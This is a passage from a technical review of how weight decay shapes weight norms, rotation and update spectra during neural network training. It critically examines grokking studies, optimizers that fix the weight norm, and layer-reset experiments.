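This derivation doesn't require scale invariance, because random updates are perpendicular to W on average. But real gradients for a matrix without normalization can have a consistent component along W, which acts like extra or reduced weight decay.

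### Measured rotation in trained networks

Wan and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a fixed learning rate of 0.2 and a decay coefficient of 0.0001. For these settings, the formulas give a rotation of 0.0063 radians per step for plain SGD and 0.0046 with momentum 0.9. The angles they measured in one layer closely matched both values.

Kosson and colleagues found similar agreement between measured and predicted rotation for the scale-invariant layers of a ResNet-50 trained with momentum and a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model trained with AdamW. They normalized each neuron's weights in the GPT-2 model to make them scale-invariant. Without this normalization, the rotation was often still close to the prediction. The ResNet's last layer, which isn't scale-invariant, turned more slowly than predicted.

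They also tested whether the rotation accounts for the benefit of weight decay. They replaced decay with a rule that holds each neuron's norm constant and turns its weights by the predicted equilibrium angle on average. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 reached 92.2% test accuracy with AdamW, 91.1% without decay and 92.4% with the new rule. With unchanged settings, however, a translation model's BLEU score fell from 34.6 to 20.0 under the new rule. The original weight decay was too weak to bring the model near equilibrium during training, so the predicted angle was much too small. After light tuning, the model scored 34.7.

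The translation model shows that the equilibrium formulas don't apply to every run. If ηλ times the number of steps is far below 1, decay has hardly acted on the weights. Whether decay is decoupled from the gradient, as in AdamW, also matters. When Kosson and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 using Adam with an L₂ penalty in the loss, the rotation per step varied by a factor of about 30 between layers, but under AdamW all layers turned at similar rates. In an Adam run with an L₂ penalty, a layer may have moved further than the others only because its gradients were a different size.

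### The running example with decay

In the running example, the initial weights decay with a time constant of 1/(ηλ), or about 33,000 steps. The equilibrium norm is √(0.0003 × 1,048,576/0.2), or 39.7, 24% above the initial norm of 32. At equilibrium, the matrix turns by about 0.0018 radians per step, or a tenth of a degree.

Over longer periods, the matrix turns further than it would if steps of this size were independent, because momentum makes neighbouring steps similar. In equilibrium, if the gradients are pure noise, the cosine between the weights at two checkpoints k steps apart is exp(−ηλk). For 10,000 steps the cosine is 0.74, an angle of 42°, whereas independent steps would give about 10°.

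We can now add decay to the noise-only calculation of distance. Let a = exp(−ηλt) be the fraction of W_0 that remains after t steps at a constant learning rate. Then

d_F² = (1 − a)² + 1.54(1 − a²),

where the first term comes from the lost part of W_0 and the second from accumulated noise. The factor 1.54 is the squared ratio of the equilibrium norm to the initial norm.

| Step | Norm of W_t | Cosine with W_0 | d_F | Part of W_0 removed |
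|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32.5 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 35.7 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 26% |
| 33,000 | 38.7 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 39.6 | 0.04 | 1.56 | 95% |
| Long run | 39.7 | 0 | 1.59 | 100% |

At 10,000 steps, the distance is slightly below the free walk's 0.96. In the long run, W_t is perpendicular to W_0 and has norm 39.7, so the distance levels off at √(32² + 39.7²)/32 = 1.59. If the norm is instead held fixed at 32, perpendicular matrices are √2, or 1.41, times the initial norm apart.

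A feature that training maintains would keep the weights from turning completely away from their earlier direction. If fixed directions account for 10% of the squared norm in equilibrium and the rest is noise, the cosine between distant checkpoints levels off at 0.1 instead of falling to zero. The long-run value of d_F is almost the same with or without such a feature, so it is useful to also plot the cosine against the gap between checkpoints.

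### Subtracting the decayed initial weights

After 10,000 steps, ΔW contains −0.26 W_0, a negative copy of the initial weights. To remove it, we subtract only the part of W_0 that decay would have left:

corrected update = W_t − exp(−ηλt) · W_0.

By the earlier expression for W_t, this is exactly the sum of all past updates, each reduced by the decay since it was made. If the learning rate changes, ηt becomes the sum of the learning rates used so far:

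corrected update = W_t − exp(−λ(η₁ + η₂ + … + η_t)) · W_0.

If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over the 10,000 steps, the learning rates sum to 1.5 instead of 3, and decay removes 14% of W_0 instead of 26%. Some programs decay the weights by λ per step without multiplying by the learning rate, and many don't decay biases or normalization gains. It therefore helps to check the code first.

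In the running example, the correction lowers the noise-only distance at 10,000 steps only slightly, from 0.87 to 0.83. The correction matters more when decay is strong. With λ = 1, a decay coefficient used in some of the grokking runs described earlier, decay removes 26% of W_0 in 1,000 steps. The noise then has Frobenius norm 8.4, and the negative copy of W_0 has norm 8.3. The bulk of the singular values ends at 0.74 for ΔW and at 0.53 for the corrected update. A feature of strength 0.35 would be an outlier only in the corrected update, at 0.55.

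In a fine-tuned model, the negative copy of W_0 that weight decay adds to ΔW can create a false outlier, because W_0 is already trained and has strong directions. Suppose the largest singular value of W_0 is 20. Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay coefficient of 0.1 removes 2% of W_0. This leaves a singular value of about 0.4 in ΔW, while gradient noise of equal strength in every entry would produce no singular value above 0.13. The leading direction of the update would then be the base model's leading direction, which weight decay has weakened.

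The correction can also introduce an error. If the loss depends on part of W_0, the gradients will restore what decay removes. ΔW then contains no negative copy of that part, but the corrected update contains a positive one. We can check for this by computing

b = ⟨W_t, W_0⟩/‖W_0‖².

In the running example, decay and noise alone should leave b at 0.74 ± 0.001 after 10,000 steps. A value near 1 means the gradients have restored most of W_0. For a fine-tuned model, a single average over the whole matrix may hide differences between directions, so we should also compare the leading directions of both versions of the update with those of W_0.

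The same formula works with a later checkpoint in place of W_0 if the sum covers only the learning rates since that checkpoint. But the corrected difference includes the updates needed to maintain a feature. A feature that stays at strength 1 for 10,000 steps contributes 0.26 to the corrected difference and nothing to the ordinary one, so the ordinary difference is better for finding out whether a feature has grown.

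### False signs of a transition

**Approach to equilibrium.** If the initial norm is far from its equilibrium value, the weights can change a lot without the network learning anything. With λ = 1, the equilibrium norm in the running example is 12.5, so the norm falls by 61%, mostly within the first few thousand steps. The singular values of W_t fall with it. This takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps, the same scale as the delay in many grokking runs. So if the weight norm changes at about the same time as test accuracy rises, that is weak evidence that one caused the other.

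Most large runs start with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. During a linear warm-up, the distance due to noise grows as t^1.5 instead of √t. In the running example, with a 1,000-step warm-up, noise alone would raise the leading singular value of ΔW from about 0.09 at step 400 to 0.25 at step 800. Such a near-tripling within a few hundred steps might look like a new feature.

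Suppose the learning rate in the running example drops to a tenth after the weights have reached equilibrium. The rotation per step immediately falls to a tenth too, 0.00018 radians. At the new equilibrium it would be 0.00056 radians, but the norm must first shrink from 39.7 to 12.5, which takes hundreds of thousands of steps. A plot of distance from initialization would bend sharply at the drop, and a reader might take this as a sign that feature learning had ended.

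Wan and colleagues saw the same lag in ResNet-50 when they cut the learning rate tenfold at 30, 60 and 80 epochs (passes over the data). After the first cut, the rotation reached its new theoretical value within 15 epochs, but after the later cuts it stayed below the theoretical value until training ended. When they also divided the weight norm by the fourth root of 10 at each cut, the rotation matched the theory immediately.

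The loss also often falls quickly after a learning-rate drop. Wen and colleagues explain this by picturing the loss as a river valley, in which noise makes the weights bounce between steep walls while they slowly move downstream. A lower learning rate reduces the bouncing and reveals progress the network had already made. If this is right, the distance curve can bend just as the loss drops, without a new feature forming at that moment.

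Smooth schedules have a similar effect on the norm. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW, Wen and colleagues found that the norms of the attention matrices rose rapidly during warm-up and fell as the learning rate decreased.

Singular values are not directly comparable between runs with different weight decay. In LLaMA-type language models of width 512, *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* found that all the singular values of a trained matrix scaled with √(η/λ), while the shape of the spectrum hardly changed. At the same learning rate η, a run with a quarter of the weight decay λ would therefore have singular values twice as large. Dividing each matrix's singular values by its Frobenius norm removes this difference.

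Wen and colleagues trained one model with a learning rate of 0.002 and a decay coefficient of 0.2, and another with 0.004 and 0.1. The product ηλ was the same for both, so the formula predicts the same rotation per step. The two loss curves nearly coincided, but the norms of the attention matrices they measured were about twice as large in the second model.

For any known schedule, we can calculate how much movement to expect from noise alone. Let s be the standard deviation of the initial entries and r the norm of the corrected update divided by that of W_0. Starting from r = 0, repeat

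r² ← (1 − η_tλ)² r² + (η_t/s)²

for every step. This includes warm-up, drops and decay, but assumes AdamW with pure gradient noise and ignores the short delay due to momentum. A measured curve that bends when the calculated one does is probably following the schedule.

### Decay and relative update size across widths

Recent work treats weight decay mainly as a way to control relative update size, the norm of one update divided by the norm of the weights. Kosson and colleagues' study of LLaMA-type models examined what happens when μP lowers the learning rate η in proportion to width. Relative updates in equilibrium are smaller in wider networks if the weight decay coefficient λ stays the same, but raising λ in proportion to width keeps both ηλ and the relative updates constant.

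The second rule kept the relative change in the representations similar across widths for most of training, and the best learning rate for a narrow network also worked well for a wide one. With constant λ, neither was true in their longer experiments. This is consistent with their measurements showing that updates lost alignment with inputs early in these models' training.

*Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules* proposes raising λ only with the square root of the width. The goal is to keep the ratio of a layer's output size to its input size constant, and the paper uses the largest singular value as a check. In its experiments, this value was proportional to √(η/λ) × width^0.75, so the square-root rule keeps it constant when combined with μP's learning rates. But the weights of wider networks then turn more slowly. The table compares the rules for the running example widened from 1024 to 4096,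 with its learning rate lowered to 0.000075.

| Rule for λ | λ at width 4096 | Time constant (steps) | Rotation per step | Long-run d_F from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 133,000 | 0.0009 | 1.59 |
| Square root of width | 0.2 | 67,000 | 0.0013 | 1.33 |
| Proportional to width | 0.4 | 33,000 | 0.0018 | 1.18 |

The two proposals hold different quantities constant, so the experiments don't show that the findings of either are wrong. The noise baseline differs between them, which matters when comparing distances. A wide run could end closer to its initial weights than a narrow one simply because of the rule for λ.

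*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) instead changes the decay over time, multiplying it by the current learning rate divided by the peak learning rate, so that it weakens faster as training proceeds. Apte tested this with Muon, an optimizer that makes all the singular values of each update roughly equal. In a model with 932 million parameters, the typical size of a weight fell by about 60% from its peak under constant λ but stayed nearly flat under the new rule. At the end of training, the weights under the new rule were about 5.4 times as large as those under constant λ.

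The new rule matched the ordinary run's best validation loss in about 30% fewer steps. Apte used the same coefficient of 0.1 for both, but the new rule applies less decay in total, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain a smaller constant coefficient would have provided. To compute the corrected update for a run with the new rule, we replace each learning rate η_s in the sum with η_s²/η_max, where η_max is the peak learning rate.

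### Optimizers that fix the norm

If weight decay matters mainly because it sets the norm and the rotation, an optimizer could set both directly. Hyperball, which Wen and colleagues introduced, does this for each attention and feed-forward matrix. Let R be the initial Frobenius norm of the matrix. Each step has two parts:

1. Rescale the optimizer's update to norm ηR and subtract it from the weights.
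2. Rescale the resulting matrix to norm R.

Here η is approximately the angle by which the matrix turns, and there is no weight decay. Wen and colleagues combined Hyperball with Adam and Muon. In language models with 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% more token-efficient than AdamW at reaching a given loss, compared with about 10% for Muon with ordinary weight decay. The best learning rate also varied less with model size. Across depths from 4 to 512 layers, it changed by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 3 for AdamW and 4 for ordinary Muon.

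Wen and colleagues also report a much smaller gain in a public benchmark. Muon reached an average validation loss of 3.2782 with Hyperball and 3.2790 with tuned weight decay, both in 3,325 steps. Hyperball helped Adam more, which finished in 4,875 steps instead of 5,625, though the Adam baseline was a single run.

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* that Hyperball's benefit comes mainly from a different effective learning-rate schedule. They noticed that Muon with Hyperball learned more slowly than ordinary Muon at first and overtook it later. Under a constant learning rate, the ordinary Muon weights grew in norm and turned more slowly over time, while the Hyperball weights kept turning at a nearly constant rate.

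To test this explanation, they recorded the Hyperball run's effective angular learning rate at every step. They then adjusted ordinary Muon's learning rate to match it, and also adjusted Hyperball's learning rate to match Muon's effective angular rate. With only the learning rate changed, each optimizer's validation loss largely followed the other's. They also found that lowering Hyperball's learning rate more aggressively sped up early training but could worsen the later result.

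This is good evidence that the schedule explains most of the difference in their runs, which covered only Muon and dense language models. Hyperball was still useful, because they had to run it first to find the matching schedule. Wen and colleagues describe the method as direct control of the angular step, so the disagreement is mostly about whether it offers an advantage over a well-tuned schedule. Xiao and colleagues found no direct evidence that Hyperball stays ahead throughout training.

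Fixing the norm makes distances easier to interpret, but it doesn't remove the negative copy of W_0, because rescaling the matrix after each step also shrinks what remains of the initial weights. If the running example kept its norm at 32 and turned at its equilibrium rate under pure noise, it would still lose 26% of W_0 in 10,000 steps, and d_F would be 0.72. To compute the corrected update, we need to save the rescaling factor at every step and multiply W_0 by the product of these factors before subtracting it. If the training program didn't save them, the projection b gives a good estimate of the product, provided the gradients haven't restored part of W_0.

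## What the leading update directions did during grokking

A series of 2026 preprints by Yongzhong Xu gives the most direct test so far of whether the leading directions of recent updates change when a network learns a new feature. In small networks trained on modular arithmetic, a gap in the update spectrum fell sharply in all 12 runs that grokked and in only 1 of the 24 that didn't. But 18 of those 24 runs had no weight decay, so the fall may be due to weight decay as much as to learning.

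### What the gap measures

Xu uses the trajectory matrix described earlier, whose rows are successive changes in the attention weights, and calls its leading directions the spectral edge. The main measurement is

g₂₃ = σ₂² − σ₃²,

the difference between its second and third squared singular values.

The formulas define each row as one optimizer step, but Xu saved the weights only every 100 steps, so the rows are probably differences between checkpoints. Ten rows would then cover about 1,000 steps, a long window for networks that grokked after 2,000 to 3,700 steps.

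A fall in g₂₃ can mean that the second and third directions have become equally strong, or that all updates have become smaller. If the first three squared singular values are 36, 16 and 4, g₂₃ is 12. Shrinking every update to a tenth of its length lowers g₂₃ to 0.12 but does not change the shape of the spectrum. In the grokking runs, g₂₃ fell 40-fold on average, and updates shrinking to 16% of their earlier length would be enough to produce that fall. Such uniform shrinking would not affect a ratio such as σ₂/σ₃.

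The preprints also give conflicting interpretations of the fall in g₂₃. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, interprets it as the top two directions separating from the rest, but that would normally raise g₂₃. The other papers describe the second singular value approaching the third, which fits the definition of g₂₃.

### The 36 conditions

The main experiment used a two-layer Transformer with about 290,000 weights, which learned operations on two numbers modulo 97 from half of all possible pairs. Xu trained it on six operations using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0 or 1, with three seeds for each combination. With weight decay, the networks grokked on addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b². They did not grok on a² + ab + b² or a³ + ab.

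| Operations | Decay coefficient | Runs | Runs in which the gap fell | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four that grok with decay | 1 | 12 | 12 | 40-fold |
| The same four | 0 | 12 | 0 | 1.2-fold |
| Two that do not grok | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1.5-fold |
| The same two | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1.1-fold |

The falls in the grokking runs ranged from 15-fold to 110-fold. This difference is large and consistent, but three of the preprints report the same 12 grokking runs, so their agreement isn't independent replication. They give the same average and range for the fall, although one states a window of 20 updates and the other two a window of 10.

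The networks that only memorized had the more concentrated updates. Xu measured the ratio between neighbouring singular values at the main gap in the spectrum, which early in training averaged 2.83 without decay and 1.40 with decay. The Xu paper that develops the theory gives 2.58 instead of 2.83 for what appears to be the same comparison. With either value, using concentrated updates as a sign of feature learning would have picked the wrong runs.

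Xu attributes the difference to memorization, in which gradients from successive steps point in similar directions. But the networks with decay were also still memorizing at that stage, so the comparison is between training with and without decay. Decay may cause the difference by adding a second consistent movement, towards zero, to a spectrum that the gradient would otherwise dominate.

### Whether the gap follows decay or grokking

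The six runs that had decay but did not grok are the most useful controls. The gap fell in at most one of them, so decay alone is probably not enough to make it fall.

However, these runs used different and apparently harder operations. The gradients may shrink once the network fits its data on an easier operation, leaving weight decay to dominate the updates, but stay large on a harder one. The gap could then fall only on the easier operations even if it had no direct connection to the feature. Counting operations instead of runs, the comparison at equal weight decay is between four operations and two, and randomly dividing six operations into groups of those sizes would produce the same split once in 15 times.

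The single exception could change the interpretation considerably, but the preprints describe it inconsistently. The table above lists it among the runs with decay that did not grok, and the accompanying text describes a late event at step 41,700 in one of the two harder operations. Xu also reports an event at step 41,700, but in a run without decay that eventually grokked. According to the theory paper, that run was learning a² + b².

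| Type of run | Gap fell, exception had decay | Gap fell, exception had no decay |
|---|---|---|
| Decay, grokked | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Decay, did not grok | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| No decay, grokked | no such runs | 1 of 1 |
| No decay, did not grok | 0 of 18 | 0 of 17 |

If the second version is correct, the gap fell in every run that grokked and in no other. That would be better evidence for a connection with grokking than the main result, because one of the runs had no decay. However, that is a single run and would need repeating.

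The original table's average of 1.5 over six runs is another reason to doubt the first version. If it is an ordinary average, it can't include a 15-fold fall, which alone would raise it to at least 2.5. The same theory paper also says that none of the 12 no-decay runs grokked and, elsewhere, that there were no false positives. The raw curve for the run with the reported 15-fold fall would resolve most of the confusion.

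The results on two other tasks are less clear. In Dyck, the network tracks how deeply brackets are nested, and in SCAN, it translates commands such as "jump left twice" into sequences of actions. Xu found that the gap fell by an average of 33-fold and 43-fold in the runs that grokked on these tasks, but it also fell in the controls, though more gradually. A rule based on a fall of a given size would therefore need to specify how quickly the fall must happen.

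### Whether the gap gives an early warning

In the modular arithmetic runs, the gap had already fallen by the step at which Xu recorded grokking. This is evidence that the gap can give early warning of grokking only if each window is labeled by its last step. The theory paper labels windows by their first step in one definition and by their last step in another.

In its experiments with small language models, the order depended on the length of the window. In a model with 51 million parameters trained on short stories, the validation loss changed before the gap ratio when the window had 10 updates, but after it when the window had 20. Xu presents this reversal as a prediction of the theory, but labeling windows by their first step would also produce it, since a longer window includes more later updates.

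In one version of the analysis, Xu also chose the gap whose ratio correlated best with validation loss. A window of 10 updates has nine such ratios, and the best of them will usually show some correlation even if none has a special connection with learning. Choosing the gap on one run and testing it on another would avoid this selection bias.

### The gradient's share of the movement

AdamW's update is the sum of a gradient part and a decay part, and the decay part can be calculated exactly from the current weights. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu (2026) projected both parts onto the first direction of the trajectory matrix and compared their energy, presumably meaning squared length, to find out which part moved the weights along that direction. If the gradient part contributes a movement of 3 and the decay part a movement of 1, the gradient's share is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%.

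| Task | Gradient's share before grokking | At grokking | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck | 97.6% | 5.3% | 87% |
| SCAN | 88.7% | 0.2% | 2% |

Before grokking in Dyck, the gradient moved the weights about six times as far along the first direction as weight decay did. At grokking, it moved them about a quarter as far as weight decay did, so most of the movement along that direction was shrinkage just as the network began to generalize. This is direct evidence that the leading direction of recent updates need not be the one in which a feature is growing.

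The late value for Dyck doesn't fit the proposed explanation well. Xu describes a lasting change from learning to compression, but the gradient's share was back at 87% late in training. Xu accounts for this by putting modular arithmetic, Dyck and SCAN in three different classes of behaviour. Each class has only one example, so the classification can't predict anything without more tasks.

Xu also found that the gradient and weight decay pushed the weights the same way along the first direction at grokking, but opposed each other along weaker directions. Xu calls this alignment the signature of the transition. At least part of it could come from how the first direction is chosen, because picking the direction of greatest total movement favours directions in which the gradient and decay agree. Suppose decay contributes a movement of 1 in each of two directions, and the gradient contributes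 0.5 in one and −0.9 in the other. The total movement is then 1.5 where they agree and only 0.1 where they oppose each other. The runs without decay can't serve as a control, because they have no decay contribution for the gradient to align with.

In the running example, weight decay moves the matrix by about 0.096 in 100 steps, while full-strength gradient noise moves it by about 2.9. Decay moves the weights in the same direction in every row, so its singular value over ten rows is 0.096 × √10, or about 0.30. The noise rows are nearly perpendicular, so their singular values stay at about 2.9. Decay would dominate only if the gradient part shrank about tenfold. With a decay coefficient of 1, as in the grokking runs, decay's singular value would start near 3 and could compete with the noise immediately.

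### Removing the leading directions

Xu removed the first two leading directions from the Dyck network's attention weights after it had grokked, and accuracy fell by 0.58 on average over three seeds. Removing two random directions had no measurable effect. In SCAN, accuracy fell by 0.49 for a network that had grokked and by 0.03 for one that had only memorized.

Removing random directions is too weak a control here. The Dyck network has 131,072 attention weights, and two random directions contain on average only 0.0015% of the squared length of the weight vector, so removing them barely changes the weights. Weight decay moves the weights straight towards zero, so if it causes most of the movement along the first direction, that direction probably lies largely along the weight vector itself. Removing it could then delete a large part of the attention weights. This would also explain why the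 memorizing SCAN network, which had no weight decay, lost so little. A fairer control would remove components of equal length in other directions.

Small movements along the first direction, by contrast, hardly changed the network's output. Xu calls this combination a paradox and concludes that the network depends on where the direction points but not on movement along it. However, removing a direction also moves the weights along it, by the full amount they contain. So the results show that a small movement is harmless and a large one is not, just as shrinking a layer by 1% might do little while deleting it ruins the network.

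In a better test, Xu took the Dyck network after grokking, continued training it with four weight decay coefficients, and measured how well a linear probe (a linear regression on the hidden representation) could recover the nesting depth.

| Decay coefficient after grokking | Test accuracy | Weight norm | Variance explained by linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.3% | 40.4 | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 97.2% | 17.7 | 89.8% |
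| 1 (unchanged) | 98.2% | 15.3 | 85.1% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 70.9% |

Test accuracy varied by just over one percentage point, while the final weight norm varied almost threefold. A small nonlinear probe explained about 99% of the variance throughout, so the information remained available, but its form changed. Weight decay can therefore substantially change both the weights and the representation with little effect on the learned ability.

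The experiment started after the network had grokked, so it doesn't show what caused the gap to fall in the first place. Repeating it from a checkpoint just before grokking, and measuring g₂₃ in each branch, would help identify the cause.

### Changing the gradient before grokking

Xu did intervene earlier in the modular arithmetic runs. Xu took 16 leading directions of the path through weight space from a first run. In a second run, from step 500 onward, Xu left the gradient's component along those directions unchanged and multiplied the rest of the gradient by 1 − s.

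With s = 0.75, grokking came 600 to 800 steps later than normal. With s = 1, which removes everything outside the leading directions, none of the 12 runs grokked. Xu concludes that grokking requires movement along the leading directions. But the experiment weakens or removes only the other directions, so it directly implies that grokking also needs movement outside the leading ones.

As a control, Xu repeated the procedure with 16 random directions. Partial suppression then changed the timing by less than 50 steps. This doesn't show that the leading directions are special, because partial suppression in the control would have little effect whichever directions mattered. In a space of 290,000 dimensions, 16 random directions contain only about 0.7% of a typical gradient's length. Multiplying the rest by 1 − s is almost the same as multiplying the whole gradient by 1 − s, and Adam divides out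 any such constant factor. At s = 1, the random version also prevented grokking.

To test the leading directions themselves, we would remove only the gradient's component along them and compare the result with removing a component of equal length along other directions. We would do the same for weight decay, because it can move the weights along a direction even after the gradient no longer does.

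Xu also pushed the weights in directions where the result of two training steps depended strongly on their order, a sign of a curved loss surface. The pushes were 50 to 500 times as long as a gradient step. All 27 runs still grokked at about the usual time. This is evidence against the idea that curvature alone triggers grokking, but the experiment didn't test the leading update directions.

Xu also measured how well a direction's singular value predicted its importance in a network that learned three arithmetic tasks. At nine checkpoints around the transition, Xu estimated how moving in each direction would immediately affect the test loss. The singular values had almost no correlation with these effects, but after training had converged, their rank correlation with each direction's total effect was 0.98. A large singular value may therefore identify directions that have mattered over a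 long period without showing which one matters at the current point in training. Xu calls the analysis a causal intervention, but the effects at the transition are first-order estimates, and the analysis covers one seed.

### What the leading directions encode

If the leading directions build a feature, moving the weights along them should affect inputs in a pattern that suits the task. For modular addition, the natural patterns are waves that repeat as the sum goes from 0 to 96 and back to 0. Xu looked for them as follows:

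1. Move the attention weights along one direction by 0.5% of their norm.
2. For every pair of inputs, measure the squared change in the final hidden representation.
3. Average this change over all pairs with the same sum.
4. Split the resulting curve into waves of different frequencies and find the share of its power in the strongest one.

After the network had grokked addition, the strongest frequency held 33%, 16% and 40% of the power in the first three directions, respectively. All three peaked at frequency 25 or 26. For multiplication, the power was similarly concentrated on one frequency once Xu grouped the inputs by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The strongest frequency's share of the power in the first direction rose from 5.4% to 32%.

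The comparison with chance overstates these results. Xu uses a baseline of 2.1%, the average share of one frequency out of 48. But the method selects the strongest frequency, which in a random curve holds about 9% on average. The largest value for addition is therefore about four times the chance level, not nineteen. The fourth and fifth directions, which lie outside the leading group, had shares of 18% and 12%, and the fifth also peaked at frequency 26.

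For subtraction, the leading directions were no more concentrated than the others, as Xu acknowledges. For a² + b², none of the five kinds of wave Xu tried fitted well. The Fourier evidence thus supports the claim in two of the four tasks, and these spectra come from one seed.

They also come from checkpoints after grokking, when the network already used particular frequencies to compute its answers, so disturbing its weights in almost any direction might produce a response at those frequencies. Xu also reports a strong peak in addition at the transition itself, which is more relevant. Repeating the measurement with random weight directions at the same checkpoint would show how much of the pattern is specific to the leading direction.

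When one network learned addition, multiplication and a² + b² together, addition's frequency accounted for 20% of the power in its leading directions, compared with 9% in a network trained on a² + b² alone. Xu takes this as evidence that the quadratic task reuses the addition feature. But this result has the same difficulty, because the tasks shared all the layers in which Xu measured the response. Addition's frequency could therefore appear there even if the quadratic task didn't use it.

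### Gaps in the weights themselves

The current weights also change around grokking, but the order of events depends on the task. Xu found that in Dyck and SCAN, the first two singular values of the query matrix, one of the attention layer's weight matrices, were almost equal when the network grokked (a ratio of 1.02 to 1.19). The ratio later reached 1,756 to 3,187 in Dyck and 6 to 12 in SCAN. It stayed below 1.2 in the runs without decay.

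Weight decay can produce this growth without new learning. If the task keeps the first singular value constant while decay shrinks the second by 0.1% per step, the ratio passes 3,000 after about 8,000 steps. A large ratio late in training may therefore mean only that the network needs one direction and no longer uses the other.

In modular arithmetic, the gap between the second and third singular values in the weight spectrum fell by a factor of 4 to 8 before grokking. In one addition run, Xu found that this gap began to fall at step 1,400, the first two singular values were nearly equal at step 1,700 and separated at step 2,800, and the network grokked at step 3,100. The first value therefore separated from the second before the network generalized, whereas in Dyck and SCAN it did so afterwards.

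The theory covers both cases by treating either the opening or the closing of a gap as a possible transition, which makes it harder to test. To be useful for monitoring a new task, it would have to predict which gap will change, in which direction and by how much.

Yunis uses effective rank instead of individual gaps and reports a more consistent pattern across a wider range of networks. The effective rank of the weights fell as a Transformer grokked on modular addition and as a 12-layer network grokked on handwritten digits. Neither grokking nor low-rank weights occurred without enough weight decay. This supports a connection between grokking and low-rank weights but leaves the same ambiguity as Xu's main controls.

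Rank can also fall without grokking. The image, speech and language networks described earlier had lower rank with more weight decay, and they had no long delay between fitting the training data and generalizing.

Yunis also compared networks trained on true and random labels. The weights were high-rank with random labels and much lower-rank with true labels, which also gave more alignment between the singular vectors of neighbouring layers. This comparison is more useful for separating learning from decay, because the difference comes from changing the labels. However, it doesn't show when a feature formed, and the spectrum of W_t also depends on how much of the random initial matrix each run retains.

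### An experiment that could decide the question

A decisive experiment needs runs with different outcomes but the same decay, learning rate, optimizer, batch size and number of steps. The simplest way to get them is to train on one operation and vary the number of training examples. The network should memorize without generalizing when it has too few examples, grok when it has somewhat more, and generalize almost immediately when it has many.

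Near the boundary, some seeds may grok while others with the same number of examples don't. Those pairs would be especially valuable because they would also control for the amount of data. A failed run has no grokking step, so we would compare it with a successful run at the same training step.

The measurement should also remove decay from the updates, using the correction from the previous section. For checkpoints D steps apart and a constant learning rate, each row of the trajectory matrix would be

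W_{t+D} − (1 − ηλ)^D W_t.

We would then report the length of the rows separately from the ratios of their singular values, so that a general slowdown can't look like a change in shape.

A second set of runs should use a task on which networks generalize late without weight decay, such as the quadratic task of Kumar and colleagues, described earlier, trained with plain gradient descent. If the corrected spectrum changes when those networks learn their feature, and also differs between successful and failed runs with equal decay, then decay probably does not explain the change. If the spectrum changes only when decay is present, or changes equally in successful and failed runs, it is not a reliable sign that a network has learned a feature.

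## Putting layers back to their initial weights to find where learning happened

To test whether a network depends on what a layer learned, we can reset that layer to its initial weights and measure how far accuracy falls. None of the spectral measurements so far tests this dependence. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) did this reset experiment with image classifiers in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* and could reset many layers, one at a time, with almost no loss of accuracy.

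### The reset test

The test needs saved checkpoints but no further training:

1. Load the final checkpoint.
2. Replace the weights of one layer and leave all the others as they are.
3. Measure accuracy on test data without retraining.
4. Restore the layer and repeat with the next one.

There are several choices for the replacement:

- **Initial weights (re-initialization).** This sets the layer's accumulated update to zero.
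- **Weights from an earlier checkpoint (rewinding).** This removes only the changes made since then.
- **Fresh random weights from the same distribution (re-randomization).** This removes both ΔW and the particular W_0 the layer started from.

Zhang and colleagues call a layer critical if resetting it causes a large drop in accuracy. They first called the other layers ambient, then robust in the journal version (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2022). They set no threshold because the difference between the two kinds was obvious in their networks.

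Repeating the test for every layer and checkpoint gives a map of where and when learning mattered. Suppose a network with three layers reaches 98% test accuracy, and resetting one layer at a time gives these accuracies:

| Layer reset | To initial weights | To step 1,000 | To step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 85% | 98% |
| Second | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Third | 40% | 42% | 97% |

The final network's accuracy depends on changes to the first layer that happened mostly before step 1,000 and changes to the third layer between steps 1,000 and 10,000. It hardly depends on the second layer's training. If the leading singular value of ΔW tripled in the second layer at step 5,000, the jump made little difference to accuracy. If it tripled in the third layer, resetting that layer to checkpoints from just before and after the jump would be a useful next test.

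Each entry shows how well a layer's old weights work with the final versions of the other layers, not how accurate the network was at that step. Accuracy doesn't have to rise from left to right. When Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with weight decay and batch normalization, many layers were more sensitive to being reset to the end of the first epoch than to initialization. On CIFAR-10, the weights were further from initialization after that epoch than at the end of training, which may explain the result, but this relation was not clear on ImageNet.

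### Which layers mattered in image classifiers

Zhang and colleagues trained their networks for 100 epochs using SGD with momentum. They used neither weight decay nor batch normalization, except in a few comparisons.

The simplest network tested was an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 256 units. Resetting the first layer to its initial weights badly hurt the network's performance, but resetting any other layer did little harm. Giving any layer new random weights reduced accuracy to chance. So the first layer had learned to produce outputs that suited the particular random weights above it. Wider networks tolerated resets of their upper layers better. The same was true on CIFAR-10, a harder task, though the effect was weaker.

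The VGG networks had more critical layers, but these were also near the input. In ResNets, the critical layers were spread through the network. A ResNet is divided into stages of several residual blocks. A residual block adds its result F(h) to its input h, so the input also reaches the next block directly. The first block of each stage tended to be critical. This block changes the size of the representation, so it can't pass its input on unchanged.

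The table gives test error in percent. For the third column, Zhang and colleagues reset one residual block at a time, leaving out the first block of each stage, and averaged the results. For the last two columns, they trained new networks in which all those blocks stayed at their initial weights or were absent.

| Task and network | Fully trained | One block reset | Blocks never trained | Blocks removed |
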